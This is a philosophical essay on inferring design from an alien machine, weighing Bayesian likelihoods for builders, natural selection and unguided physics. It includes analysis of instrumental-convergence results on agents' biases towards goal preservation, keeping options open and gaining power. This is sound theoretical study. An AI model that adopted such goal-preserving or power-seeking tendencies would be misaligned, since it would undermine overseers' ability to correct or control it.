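She is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain act is an average over many random scores, so it is usually close to the mean. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while each of two others leads to any of a hundred worlds with equal probability, and the scores all come from the same bell curve. About half the time the certain world has an above-average score, which is usually enough to beat both of the others. She therefore chooses the certain act about 48% of the time and each of the uncertain ones about 26% of the time.

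She is also biased towards keeping her desires as they are. In Gallow's example, she will eventually choose between two prizes, a and b. She is sure to take a if she changes her desires now, but will take whichever prize she currently prefers if she keeps them. So she compares one world, in which she changes her desires and gets a, with the better of two worlds in which she doesn't change them. This comparison has the same structure as the statue and workshop example, with n equal to 2. If the scores all have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

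The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize every day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of all the rest, so she will probably wait. Gallow shows that this kind of bias also arises if she chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, since only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting.

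He found no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. In one of his examples, the last bias he did find favours risking death, though it may look like a reason to stay alive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so if she commits herself to a plan, she will probably play. The results of technology are often hard to predict, so the bias against chance may count against it.

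Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent can fail to take the means to a goal only while it has that goal, so an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail in this way. This doesn't obviously refute Gallow's calculation, since Sia judges a change in her desires by the desires she has while she is still deciding. But the dispute matters to the traveller, because if rational builders may drop their goals at any time, she can't infer from their rationality that their goals will last, and has to rely on her ordered prior for that.

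### Plans that share a first step

The most useful reply to Gallow's 2023 online draft came from a reader in the discussion below it, who objected that Gallow's basic result compares complete plans, while the claim about convergent means concerns what good plans have in common. Suppose an agent can either choose a statue or set up a workshop and make one of 99 things. Given any two of these hundred complete plans, each is equally likely to be preferred to the other. But 99 of them begin with setting up the workshop, so the best plan begins that way 99% of the time.

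Gallow had already allowed for part of this in reply to an earlier comment. He said that Sia would be drawn towards a powerful first step because more plans contain it, but also pushed away from it because its results are less predictable. He didn't know which tendency would be stronger.

The reader then described a case designed to exclude both. The state of the world is a list of a thousand numbers, and the agent has a million turns. On each turn it can change one number by 0.01. If it spends a turn improving its technology, it can change numbers by 0.1 from then on. The improvement doesn't alter how many actions are available, and everything is predictable. The reader expected nearly all random goals to favour improving the technology early.

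The example is a good one, but it works only with a suitable prior. The outcome depends heavily on the distribution of desires, not just "a little", as the reader conceded. Suppose, as Gallow does, that the values of different histories are independent, and suppose also that they all have the same distribution. If every first action leads to the same number of distinct histories, the best history is equally likely to begin with any of them, so better technology has no advantage.

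Improving technology is more likely to be the best first step if similar outcomes have similar values. Suppose ten plans begin without the improvement and end in much the same place, because small changes don't carry the agent far. Ten others begin with the improvement and end in ten quite different places. If all twenty outcomes have independent values, each kind of beginning is best half the time. If outcomes in the same place instead have the same value, the ten plans without the improvement amount to a single option, and improving the technology is best with probability 10/11.

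Another reader of the draft made the same complaint about Gallow's prior, and considered it very unrealistic to treat similar worlds as unrelated. This reader also had a deeper objection to the whole project, arguing that "most goals" means nothing until somebody chooses how to count goals, and that any choice is arbitrary. For AI systems, the reader thought the only non-arbitrary choice was the distribution of goals that the actual training process produces. Gallow answered a similar challenge by saying that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and that anyone who rejected it should propose another. Both have a point. For alien builders, the equivalent of the training process would be whatever history gave them their goals, and the traveller knows nothing about that history.

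### What ignorance about goals allows one to predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tried to find out how much follows merely from not knowing an agent's goals. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and they maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He requires the prior over goals to be symmetric, to rule out no range of goals in advance, and to give zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent has no real goal. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

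He then defines three strengths of convergence for any ranking of the situations an agent might put itself in. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two ranked situations is at least as likely to choose the higher one, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every prior that meets the three conditions.

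Each ranking he considers defines "more power" differently. In all of them, an agent's power depends on the lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. His first proposition concerns the ranking on which an agent has more power if it keeps every lottery it already has and gains others. This ranking is weakly and strictly convergent, but not absolutely convergent, because the agent may have no use for the added lotteries and so be indifferent between the two situations.

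The second proposition requires that, whatever lottery the agent had before, it can now shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Ranking the new situation above the old is then absolutely convergent, because any agent that isn't wholly indifferent can make the outcomes it likes slightly more probable. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might have roughly this effect, though he admits that it takes a good deal of idealisation to say that a resource helps with every goal.

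Real options seldom contain one another so neatly, so the third proposition ignores which particular outcomes are involved. It counts one situation as more powerful than another if the first's range would include the second's after some outcomes were swapped. This ranking is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down counts as more powerful. But both lower lotteries just move probability from A to B. An agent that prefers B goes down, while one that prefers A goes up and gains nothing from the extra option below. Under a symmetric prior, these two kinds of agent are equally likely.

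Tarsney reaches a more favourable view of survival than Gallow does because Tarsney supposes that a living agent could get the one lottery left to a dead agent by doing nothing. Staying alive can then only add to the lotteries available to it. Gallow's worlds include everything that happens, so a world where Sia lives and does nothing differs from one where she dies, and she may prefer either. Survival is also attractive in Turner and colleagues' model, and there too the reward depends on the state the agent reaches, not on how it got there.

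Tarsney's last proposition sets a limit on all such results. No ranking that covers every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent while being strictly convergent wherever it puts one situation above another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome does better in the first situation, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better in the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. A symmetric prior can consist almost entirely of either kind of agent, so without knowing which prior is right, nobody can say which situation a random agent would be more likely to choose.

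Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent means in some sense, but that this may not predict much when options involve trade-offs. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite Gallow, wrote in December 2025 that the exact force of convergence arguments was still under investigation.

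### From choices to cables

None of these papers is about how to recognise a product, and their theorems help the traveller less than one might expect. Suppose a builder must send power to a distant workshop through an ordinary wire or a superconducting cable. By Gallow's basic result, a random goal favours the cable with probability 1/2, whether the wire wastes 1% of the power or 99%, because a history containing a wasteful wire is as likely to please Sia as one containing an efficient cable. The cable argument relies on efficiency, which is irrelevant under a prior that treats complete histories symmetrically.

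The example also gives the builder only two options. All the theorems fix the available options in advance, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. In the earlier example, where cables were one in 10^30 of all possible arrangements, a bias that made them a million times more likely would easily pass Gallow's test, yet builders would still be far less likely than unguided nature to produce one. The traveller has to compare builders with nature, but the test only compares one choice with another.

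Keeping options open is also a poor guide to what an agent will leave behind. Sia could often keep her options open best by waiting, which produces nothing for a traveller to find. The workshop is a more helpful case because it is a physical thing that a builder makes for the sake of later choices. A stock of energy would also keep options open, but so would an untouched seam of coal, which the agent would not have made.

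The theorems would connect better to the cable if the goals were about different things. Suppose the builders care about what the workshop produces, not how the power gets there, and always prefer more output. Then they will choose the cable whenever the output it saves is worth more than its price. If the wire delivers 80 out of 100 units of power, and the cable delivers all 100 but costs the equivalent of 5, every such builder chooses the cable, whether the workshop makes diamonds or paperclips. Their goals can otherwise be completely random. This is close to Tarsney's second proposition, with energy as the resource that helps with every goal under consideration.

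These assumptions belong to an ordered prior. A goal that scores only the final output is much shorter to describe than one that gives every history its own score, and it scores very different routes to the same result equally. The theorems therefore don't replace the ordered prior, but they show more exactly what it has to provide. It has to favour goals that depend on results, give similar results similar scores and last long enough for the preparations to be useful, but it need not favour energy or cables as such.

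Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the convergence argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. This is fairly clear for builders who want more diamonds, but less clear for a goal that is either met or not, such as making one perfect diamond. The cable adds nothing if the ordinary wire already delivers enough power to make that diamond.

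The traveller would still have to estimate how likely a builder that wants to move energy is to make this particular cable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the weight of her prior is on goals that benefit from more energy at a distance, that one in ten builders with such goals could make a flexible superconducting cable, and that half of those would find it better than the alternatives. If no other builders would make one, the likelihood of the cable given an optimiser is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.025, which is a twelfth of the 0.3 used earlier. With the same prior odds and the same one-in-a-billion chance of a natural cable, the odds would still be 2,500 to 1 in favour of an optimiser.

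Tarsney leaves calculations of this sort to future research, and thinks the hard part is justifying a particular distribution over goals and a particular set of costs. The traveller's one-in-ten figure is also a problem, because it is a guess about what the builders were able to make and cannot be derived from any theorem about random goals.

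## Must the maker's aims and abilities be known first?

Some philosophers would object to the traveller's guess that one builder in ten could make the cable. John Venn, the Victorian logician, and Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, hold that a design hypothesis has no usable likelihood without independent evidence about the designer's goals and abilities. Sober's *The Design Argument* (2018) concentrates on two arguments for God, one from the complex features of organisms and the other from the constants of physics, but the objection applies equally to a machine on a distant planet. If the objection is right, the traveller can't assign even a low likelihood, so she has no number to put into Bayes' rule.

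### The missing likelihood

The objection has seven steps.

1. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on the other.
2. So a machine is evidence for a designer only if one can say, at least roughly, how probable the machine would be given a designer.
3. The bare statement that there was a designer doesn't settle this, because designers with different goals and abilities would make different things.
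4. The statement therefore needs extra assumptions about what the designer wanted and could do.
5. Those assumptions need support that doesn't depend on already believing that the machine had a designer.
6. Nobody has such support in the case of an unknown designer.
7. So nobody can say whether the machine is evidence for an unknown designer.

John Maynard Keynes's statement of the design argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) includes assumptions about the maker's aims and abilities. In his version, something has happened that would have been very improbable beforehand, but that one might reasonably have predicted by assuming a conscious agent with certain motives and sufficient powers. The motives and powers are needed because one can't predict anything in particular just by assuming that an agent exists.

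A court case shows how much the inference depends on the maker's aims and abilities. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey, was supposed to draw lots to decide which party came first on the ballot, which gives a party an edge. In 41 elections he put the Democrats first 40 times. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), explain that this looks like cheating because party loyalty would lead one to expect such a record, whereas a fair draw would not. Fair draws would put the Democrats first exactly 40 times out of 41 with a probability of about one in 54 billion. If a cheat puts his own party first 95% of the time (an invented figure), the probability of that record is about 26%. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 14 billion in favour of cheating.

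Someone who didn't know Caputo's party could still reason this way. If she thought a cheat equally likely to favour either party, the likelihood of the record would fall to 13%, and the ratio to 7 billion. But suppose she had no idea what a cheat might want, and treated each of the 2^41 possible sequences as equally likely to be his target. Then 40 Democrats would be exactly as improbable with cheating as without it, so the record would not be evidence of cheating. She needs some reason to think that a cheat would favour a party rather than an arbitrary sequence. Sober challenges the traveller to find a comparable reason for narrowing down what aliens want.

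The demand for independent support is meant to stop people from making up whatever assumptions fit. The assumption that builders wanted exactly this machine would have no more support than the assumption that a mind wanted one particular string of coin tosses. Someone who denies that there were builders can just as easily assume that an unknown natural process was bound to produce exactly this machine.

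### Why eliminating chance is not enough

The objection would not apply if one could detect design without a likelihood for design, that is, without estimating how probable an event would be if somebody had designed it. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, proposed such a method in *The Design Inference* (1998). His "explanatory filter" explains an event by regularity, chance or design. If the event is highly probable, one accepts regularity. If not, one accepts design when the event is extremely improbable by chance and also fits a pattern that one could describe from background knowledge, and chance otherwise.

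Fitelson and colleagues reject the method for this reason. In one of their examples, either 10% or 1% of the balls in an urn are green, and seven of the ten balls drawn are green. If the urn is large, the chance of this is roughly nine in a million with 10% green balls and one in a trillion with 1%. Rejecting every hypothesis that makes the result very improbable would mean rejecting both, although one of them must be true. Comparing the two probabilities instead favours the 10% hypothesis by a factor of about 7.5 million.

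They also discuss Jones, who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets and wins. Dembski's threshold for rejecting chance depends on how many events of the same kind ever occur. If this is the only lottery in the history of the universe, and Dembski's other conditions hold, one must conclude that the draw wasn't fair. If there are about 7,000 such lotteries, one must accept that the draw was fair, even if there is good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin rigged it. A sensible observer would give more weight to the evidence about the cousin than to the number of other lotteries.

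The filter is also too demanding, because eliminating chance altogether would require a complete list of the chance processes that could have produced the event. Fitelson and colleagues think that a person who finds a watch can reasonably infer a watchmaker without such a list, by comparing a specific design hypothesis with a specific chance hypothesis. So the traveller can draw a conclusion before she has thought of every natural process, but she must still say what builders would probably do.

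### Paley's unexplained parts

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God*, Paley relied on two features of the watch: it does something an intelligent agent would value, and it could not do so if its parts had a different shape, size or arrangement.

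Paley thought the finder could be ignorant of much else. It wouldn't weaken the conclusion if she had never seen anyone make a watch, or couldn't make one herself. It also wouldn't matter if she couldn't discover how some parts helped the watch work, or whether they did. If the watch stopped when one of these parts broke, she would know the part was useful even if she didn't understand how. If she could remove a part without affecting the movement, the other parts would still be evidence of a maker.

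In terms of likelihoods, Paley is right if unexplained parts are about as common in natural objects as in made ones. Suppose the wheels and spring give a likelihood ratio of a million in favour of a maker, and an unexplained peg is equally probable either way. The peg multiplies the odds by 1, so the conclusion doesn't change.

But Paley's finder knows that a watch tells the time, even if some of its parts puzzle her. The traveller understands some of the parts but not the whole, so Paley's remark doesn't show that she can do without knowing the overall purpose. She has to rely on what the individual parts do and how they fit together.

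Sober comes closer to her case in an endnote to an earlier essay, also called *The Design Argument* (2004). He concedes that one can infer a watchmaker without knowing exactly what the watchmaker had in mind, or even that a watch measures time. He says archaeologists sometimes dig up tools whose function they don't know and reasonably conclude that they are tools.

This is a large concession, but it is consistent with his objection. Archaeologists know that the people who might have made the tools had hands, could work stone, and had animals to cut up and hides to scrape. The endnote suggests that Sober requires evidence about the general range of a designer's goals and abilities, not about the particular goal behind the object. If so, he and the traveller disagree about whether she knows anything about what aliens might want and be able to do.

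The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection, that design inferences are legitimate only where there is already strong reason to believe in agents capable of producing the thing. This requires both that the agents exist and that they are capable. Whether they exist affects the prior odds, and the traveller doesn't need strong reason to believe in them, since the earlier calculation started from low prior odds and still reached 2,500 to 1 in favour of an optimiser. Whether they are capable affects the likelihood, and this requirement is harder to avoid, because builders who can't make a superconducting cable will never leave one behind.

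### Frequencies among known agents

In *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004), the philosopher Lydia McGrew replies to Sober that we don't need independent facts about the particular designer, because we know many agents and have seen what they make. She argues that we can get the likelihood from how often known agents make things of a certain kind.

McGrew contrasts machines with an unexplained cloud of gas. Scientists may be unable to account for the cloud, but that isn't evidence of a designer, because the agents we know don't make things like that, though they often make machines. So McGrew's method, unlike Dembski's, doesn't count every gap in natural explanation as evidence of design.

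The reply works well for an odd device found in a field. It is weaker for one found on another planet, because every machine-builder we know of is human. People have made billions of machines, but they have the same kind of body, share a planet and a history, and copy one another. Their machines are therefore closer to one observation than to billions as evidence of how many alien species would use gears.

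A single observation is still some evidence. Suppose the traveller starts out thinking that the share of machine-building species that use gears is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After learning of one species that uses them, she should expect the share to be about two thirds. But this figure depends on her initial beliefs. If she had been fairly sure that gears were peculiar to humans, learning of one species would have changed her estimate much less.

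She also has to choose how to describe what she has found. "Machine" fits a large share of what humans make, but "machine with flexible superconducting cables that work at high temperatures" fits few human products, if any. Under the narrower description, the frequency among known agents is close to zero, but a natural origin is also far less likely. McGrew's method gives no likelihood for features that known agents have never produced, unless the traveller has a reason to extend the frequencies to new cases. For example, she could argue that humans would make such cables if they could, because they already use ordinary wires for the same job, but that argument relies on more than frequencies.

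### When the product itself supports the assumptions

Boudry and Leuridan, in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (published online in 2022), reject Sober's demand that extra assumptions have independent support. They argue that this would rule out kinds of everyday reasoning that are clearly valid.

Suppose a man comes home to find all his chairs stacked in a neat pyramid in the garden. He knows of nobody who would want this, and the pyramid is his only evidence that anyone does. He still concludes that someone stacked the chairs and wanted them stacked. He could never draw this sensible conclusion if he had to establish the motive before inferring that someone had been there.

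His reasoning isn't circular, because he didn't need to think the strange motive likely in advance. If one visitor in a million would do such a thing, and wind would do it one time in a trillion, the pyramid is a million times more likely given a visitor than given wind. Once he believes there was a visitor, he can also believe the visitor had that motive.

Sober could reply that the man knows a lot about people in general, including that they can lift chairs and that some play pranks. The example therefore refutes the strict rule that one must have independent evidence of the particular goal, but not the weaker rule suggested by Sober's endnote.

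Boudry and Leuridan also explain the failure of the biological design argument differently. They think the argument is testable, and that it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and lacks *unification*, the ability to account for many facts with a few patterns of explanation. If one can adjust the designer's wishes to suit each new organism, the design hypothesis can fit any facts, but only with a fresh assumption each time. Natural selection explains many of the same facts without a new assumption for each.

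The disagreement extends to arguments from bad design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the panda's "thumb", a makeshift digit formed from a wrist bone, counts against a competent designer. Sober objects that we can't conclude this without knowing what the designer wanted. Boudry and Leuridan consider Sober's criticism of such arguments mistaken.

If they are right, the traveller should be able to test her conclusion too. Builders who wanted to move energy would connect the cable to something that supplies current and something that uses it, so finding a generator at one end and a motor at the other would strengthen her case. If thousands of similar cables lay about the plain connected to nothing, she could keep her hypothesis by supposing that the builders liked loose cables, but the extra assumption would make the hypothesis less probable.

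### Three sources for the likelihood

A likelihood for design can come from knowledge of a particular maker, from resemblance to human artefacts, or from convergence across goals.

The court in Caputo's case had knowledge of a particular maker. It knew who kept the ballots, which party he belonged to and what he stood to gain. When available, such knowledge is usually the best source, because it can make even a strange product probable. The traveller cannot use this source, because she has no records of the builders and no other products of theirs to study.

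McGrew's frequencies come from resemblance to human artefacts, and Hume criticised an older argument from such resemblance in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). He pointed out that we confidently infer a builder from a house because we have experience of builders producing houses. The inference weakens as a new case becomes less like the familiar ones, and he thought the universe was too little like a house to justify it. The alien machine is more like human machines than the universe is, since it has gears, metal parts and cables that run from place to place. This resemblance gives the traveller some evidence, but she can't tell from human history alone how far the human pattern extends.

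Convergence requires only that many possible goals would give the builders a use for the same means, so the builders needn't be like humans. Of the three sources, only convergence could provide a high likelihood for a part that humans had never made. It also satisfies Sober's demand better than one might expect. Without assuming anything about who built the machine, the traveller could establish before landing that energy is useful at a distance from its source and that ordinary wires waste some of it.

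We still have to guess what share of builders have suitable goals and what share have enough skill. The cable's existence proves that such cables are physically possible, whether or not anyone designed this one, but it doesn't show how many civilisations learn to make them.

The traveller can reply that these guesses could be very wrong without overturning her conclusion. Her odds came out at 2,500 to 1, so the likelihood given an optimiser would have to be 2,500 times lower than she estimated to bring the odds down to even. She therefore only needs good reason to think that her estimate isn't thousands of times too high.

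Sober could still ask what entitles the traveller to any figure. If probabilities must rest on observed frequencies or a well-tested theory, hers is unjustified, because nobody has surveyed alien builders. If reasoned judgement about unfamiliar cases is also allowed, she can give a rough range. Allowing it seems better here, because she also has no observed frequency for natural processes on this planet, and without such judgements she could not say that nature was an unlikely source of the cable.

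She does need a safeguard against inventing reasons after the fact, because a clever person can think of a use for almost any shape after seeing it. It would be better to ask engineers who had not seen the machine which parts they would expect from builders with many different goals. If they ranked energy-carrying cables highly, her likelihood would rest on a real prediction, much as Keynes's formulation requires.

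### Do we recognise only ourselves?

The engineers would be human too, and the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives a reason to think this matters. In the Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a planet, like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It sends down a probe, the pattern changes, and the craft sends another. Later the craft reaches Earth, transmits a radio signal and gets an answer from a mobile-phone tower. Both exchanges consist of physical processes reacting to a signal, although the one on Earth seems to involve intelligence and the other seems to be mere physics.

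Wolfram argues that the difference lies in alignment with human concepts and purposes, not in sophistication. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. If so, the weather's computations are as sophisticated as the human brain's, but they lack that alignment. He defines technology as taking things that exist in the world and applying them to human purposes. This implies that explorers would recognise something as technology only if it resembled what humans do. The traveller would notice the cable because humans already string up cables.

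His principle is a bold conjecture, but even if it is true, it doesn't defeat the cable argument. It implies that intricacy alone is poor evidence of builders, since storms would be as intricate as factories. The traveller doesn't rely on intricacy. The cable is uniform and fairly simple, and it impresses her because it carries heavy currents without resistance. An instrument could measure this without any information about human beings.

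It is harder to justify her choice to measure resistance in the first place. She could have ranked objects by smell or by the number of bubbles in them, and found that some natural rock far exceeded everything else. She says that low resistance serves many goals, but she thought of those goals herself. Wolfram adds that humans constrain most of their technology so that it takes only steps they can foresee. Builders who didn't need to foresee each step might make things that look to us like weather. The larger the share of such builders, the less likely it is that an optimiser's products will have parts we recognise.

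Resemblance and convergence lead to the same conclusion about an ordinary gearbox, so that example can't show which of them the inference depends on. Finding out requires cases where they lead to different conclusions.

Some features are common in human artefacts by convention. Most screws tighten clockwise, for example, and many instruments have scales divided into tens. If resemblance to human artefacts were the test, such features would be excellent evidence of builders. But convergence gives little reason to expect them from aliens, since the opposite thread would usually work just as well. If the machine had many of these features, the traveller should suspect that humans had been there before her.

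The opposite test would use products that do a common job well but look nothing like the human version. Experimenters could collect unfamiliar objects, some made and some natural, and give judges only measurements of how well each one conducts, bears loads or stores energy. If the judges could pick out the made objects, they would not be relying on familiar shapes. The test would still be imperfect, because humans would have made those objects.

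Independent optimisers would provide better evidence. Researchers could give computer search programs varied goals in a simulated world, with no human designs to copy, and count how often the programs arrived at something like a gear or a cable. If they seldom did, the appeal of these parts would look more like a human habit. The researchers would have to choose the goals and simulated physics carefully, because a world containing only the problems people face would favour the solutions people already use.

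Yudkowsky's cable already separates the two sources a little, because the better it is than any human cable, the less it resembles one. If the traveller relied on resemblance alone, each improvement should make her less confident that somebody built it. But an improvement can make her more confident if she relies on convergence, provided that the improvement counts against a natural origin more than against builders.

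### Makers who do not need means

John Stuart Mill noticed a limit to convergence in a different argument. His essay *Theism*, published in 1874 after his death, argues that signs of design in nature count against an all-powerful designer. To contrive something is to fit means to an end, and a maker who could get the end simply by willing it would not need means.

The earlier example of the wire and the cable shows why. The cable was worth the resources it took to make because the wire wasted power. Suppose instead that the builder can create energy at the workshop whenever she wants it. The cable would save nothing and still take resources to make, so she won't make one. If her power is so great that the cable takes no resources either, she has no reason either way. She doesn't need the workshop, since she can have the diamonds at once.

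Such a maker might still produce a cable, but a cable would be only one of an immense number of equally good options. If nothing favours one option over the others, the likelihood of a cable falls towards the tiny figure that a symmetric prior gave. Tarsney's account of power leads to the same result, since an agent that can already bring about any outcome has no power left to gain. Minsky's argument from shared limits doesn't apply to such a maker either.

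An unlimited maker could have a reason to make cables. It might like them for their own sake, choose to work through fixed physical laws, or want weaker creatures to find and use them. But there is no reason to think that most unlimited makers would share any of these goals. We would need to know something about this particular maker to give them a substantial probability. Sober's objection therefore keeps nearly all its force against a design argument for an all-powerful God, even if convergence answers it for builders with limits.

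The cable also helps to decide between the two kinds of maker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unlimited maker in a million would have a special reason to produce such a cable, while the likelihood for limited builders is 0.025, as estimated earlier. The likelihood ratio is then 25,000 to 1 in favour of limited builders.

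## How can a designer be told apart from natural selection and from unguided physics?

The earlier calculations compared builders only with unguided nature. Natural selection can also produce good solutions to practical problems, so the traveller needs to know how likely her find would be if selection had produced it.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post about the chrome machine pointed out that evolution on Earth has already produced meshing gears, electricity generators, conductors, gleaming surfaces and structures that contain metal, which covers most of what impressed the traveller. Another complained that Yudkowsky came close to repeating Paley's argument for a divine watchmaker. The best reply was that people who argue from watches to God are right that organisms are highly optimised, but wrong about what optimised them. Yudkowsky's terms allow for this because he treats intelligence as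 only one kind of optimiser.

Suppose the traveller keeps her earlier figures. A designer has a prior probability of one in 10,000 and would produce the cable with a probability of 0.025, while unguided physics would produce it with a probability of one in a billion. She now adds natural selection, with an invented prior of one in 1,000 and an invented likelihood of one in 100,000. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives odds of 2,500 to 10 to 1 for designer, selection and physics, so a designer is still more than 99% probable. If she had instead found something that selection would produce with a probability of one in 100, and the other figures were the same, the odds would be 2,500 to 10,000 to 1. She would be even more confident that there was an optimiser, but selection would be four times as probable as a designer.

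### The planthopper's gears

Natural selection can produce gears, so they aren't a safe sign of a designer. *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect* (Burrows and Sutton, 2013) describes working gears in *Issus coleoptratus*, a small flightless planthopper. Its hind legs lie beneath its body and swing in opposite directions when it jumps, so it would spin if one leg pushed off before the other. In the young insects, called nymphs, the two legs start moving within 30 millionths of a second of each other. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so such close timing is hard to achieve with nerves alone.

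The nymph has a curved strip of 10 to 12 teeth near the top of each hind leg. Each strip is less than half a millimetre long, and its teeth mesh with those on the other leg. When one leg starts to move, it drives the other.

To watch this, Burrows and Sutton fixed nymphs on their backs in modelling clay under a microscope, leaving the hind legs free. Touching the abdomen with a fine paintbrush could set off jumping movements. They filmed at 5,000 frames a second to see the gears and at 30,000 to time the legs, and used an electron microscope to see the shape of the teeth. Two observations suggest that the gears cause the close timing. When they manipulated the tendon of one leg's jumping muscle, the other leg moved too, even in a dead insect. And when the teeth occasionally failed to engage, they slipped past each other until one caught, and the second leg shot back only after that.

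Burrows told Than (2013), in *Insect Jumps Powered By Mechanical 'Gears'*, that insects and engineers had converged on a solution to the same problem. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that gears are useful for many purposes, but it also makes gears weaker evidence of a mind, to a degree that depends on how often natural selection produces them. Burrows and Sutton knew of no earlier report of animal gears that mesh and rotate like mechanical ones, although zoologists have studied a great many species. Gears are therefore unlikely to evolve in any given species, but less unlikely to evolve in at least one of the many species on a planet.

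### Four marks, and how far to trust them

Selection needs things that reproduce and pass on their differences, so its products come in families. Nymphs of related planthoppers also have gears, which each nymph grows for itself and can repair at its next moult if a tooth breaks. If the traveller found thousands of slightly different chrome machines, with small ones growing out of large ones, she should think of selection first. Reproduction is strong evidence that selection has been at work, but it doesn't exclude a designer, since people breed cattle for their own purposes and advanced builders might make machines that copy themselves. A failure to reproduce is much weaker evidence for a designer, because selection also shapes animals that make things that can't reproduce, such as a snail's shell or a spider's web.

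Another mark of selection is an awkward feature that a planner would have discarded. Selection can only modify existing forms, and each intermediate form must survive, whereas a planner can start again. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a 1966 book chapter, George Williams lists features of the human body that make sense only as products of its history. The retina is back to front, the airway crosses the path of food, and in men urine and semen leave through the same tube. He also asks why a giraffe should be limited to the same number of neck vertebrae as a mouse. Such features are strong evidence of selection, especially if many species with very different ways of life share the same one.

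Designers inherit awkward features as well. Engineers often give gear teeth a symmetrical shape, called an involute, which works in both directions. The planthopper's teeth are lopsided, like shark fins, and its gears turn under power in only one direction. Sutton told National Geographic that the insect's tooth shape, unlike the usual one, wasn't constrained by 18th-century machining techniques. In this case the human gear shows more of its history than the insect's does. An inherited constraint counts against a planner only if starting again would have been worth the effort. Planthopper nymphs have gears and adults don't, which also seems to favour a planner. Burrows and Sutton suggest that an adult, which never moults again, could not replace a broken tooth. Adults keep their legs in time by friction instead, and jump even better.

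An object may also be made of a material that living things cannot produce. One reader proposes asking whether making the material takes far more heat than the surroundings supply. This test favours a designer for the chrome machine, because no known organism smelts metal or makes flexible high-temperature superconductors. It is the most useful test for the traveller, since she can apply it to a single object, but it depends on knowing all the ways to make the material. Human glassmakers use furnaces hotter than 1,000°C, while some sponges grow skeletons of glassy silica in cold sea water. Chitons, a group of molluscs, have teeth capped with magnetite, a hard oxide of iron. Life on an alien planet could make a still wider range of materials. Volcanoes and impacts also supply great heat without any optimiser, so a material made at high temperature is evidence for a designer only if it also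 has a form that would be useful.

The last mark of a designer is a part that serves a rival organism. Williams holds that the one ultimate goal of adaptations is to spread the genes responsible for them. Selection should therefore never give one species a part that exists purely for the good of another, and Darwin accepted that a proven case would destroy his theory. A designer has no such restriction. People, for example, have bred dairy cows to give far more milk than their calves need.

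Most apparent exceptions in the wild can be explained by asking whose genes benefit. Flowers feed bees, which carry their pollen. Some oaks grow swellings that feed and shelter wasp larvae at the tree's expense, because the wasps induce the tree to grow them. The mark is strong in principle but hard to use, because the observer has to know what each organism gains.

A trait may benefit a rival by accident. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, imagine a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. It spreads quickly because its carriers outbreed other animals in the population. If food is limited, however, no more young survive than before. A predator may then switch to eating the plentiful young, and the population may even shrink. A visitor could mistake the surplus young for a food supply meant for the predator, when they are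 only a by-product of competition between parents.

Checking three of these marks requires facts about other organisms, ancestors or the whole planet. One reader of Yudkowsky's post claimed that nobody can tell that an object is the work of an intelligence without knowing a lot about its surroundings. The claim is too strong for an object made of something like a superconductor, but it is a good rule for gears.

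### Spandrels

Gould and Lewontin's title refers to the cathedral of St Mark in Venice. Its central dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. The arches made the four spandrels unavoidable, and artists then found a use for them. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher into the narrowing space. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had made the spaces to hold them.

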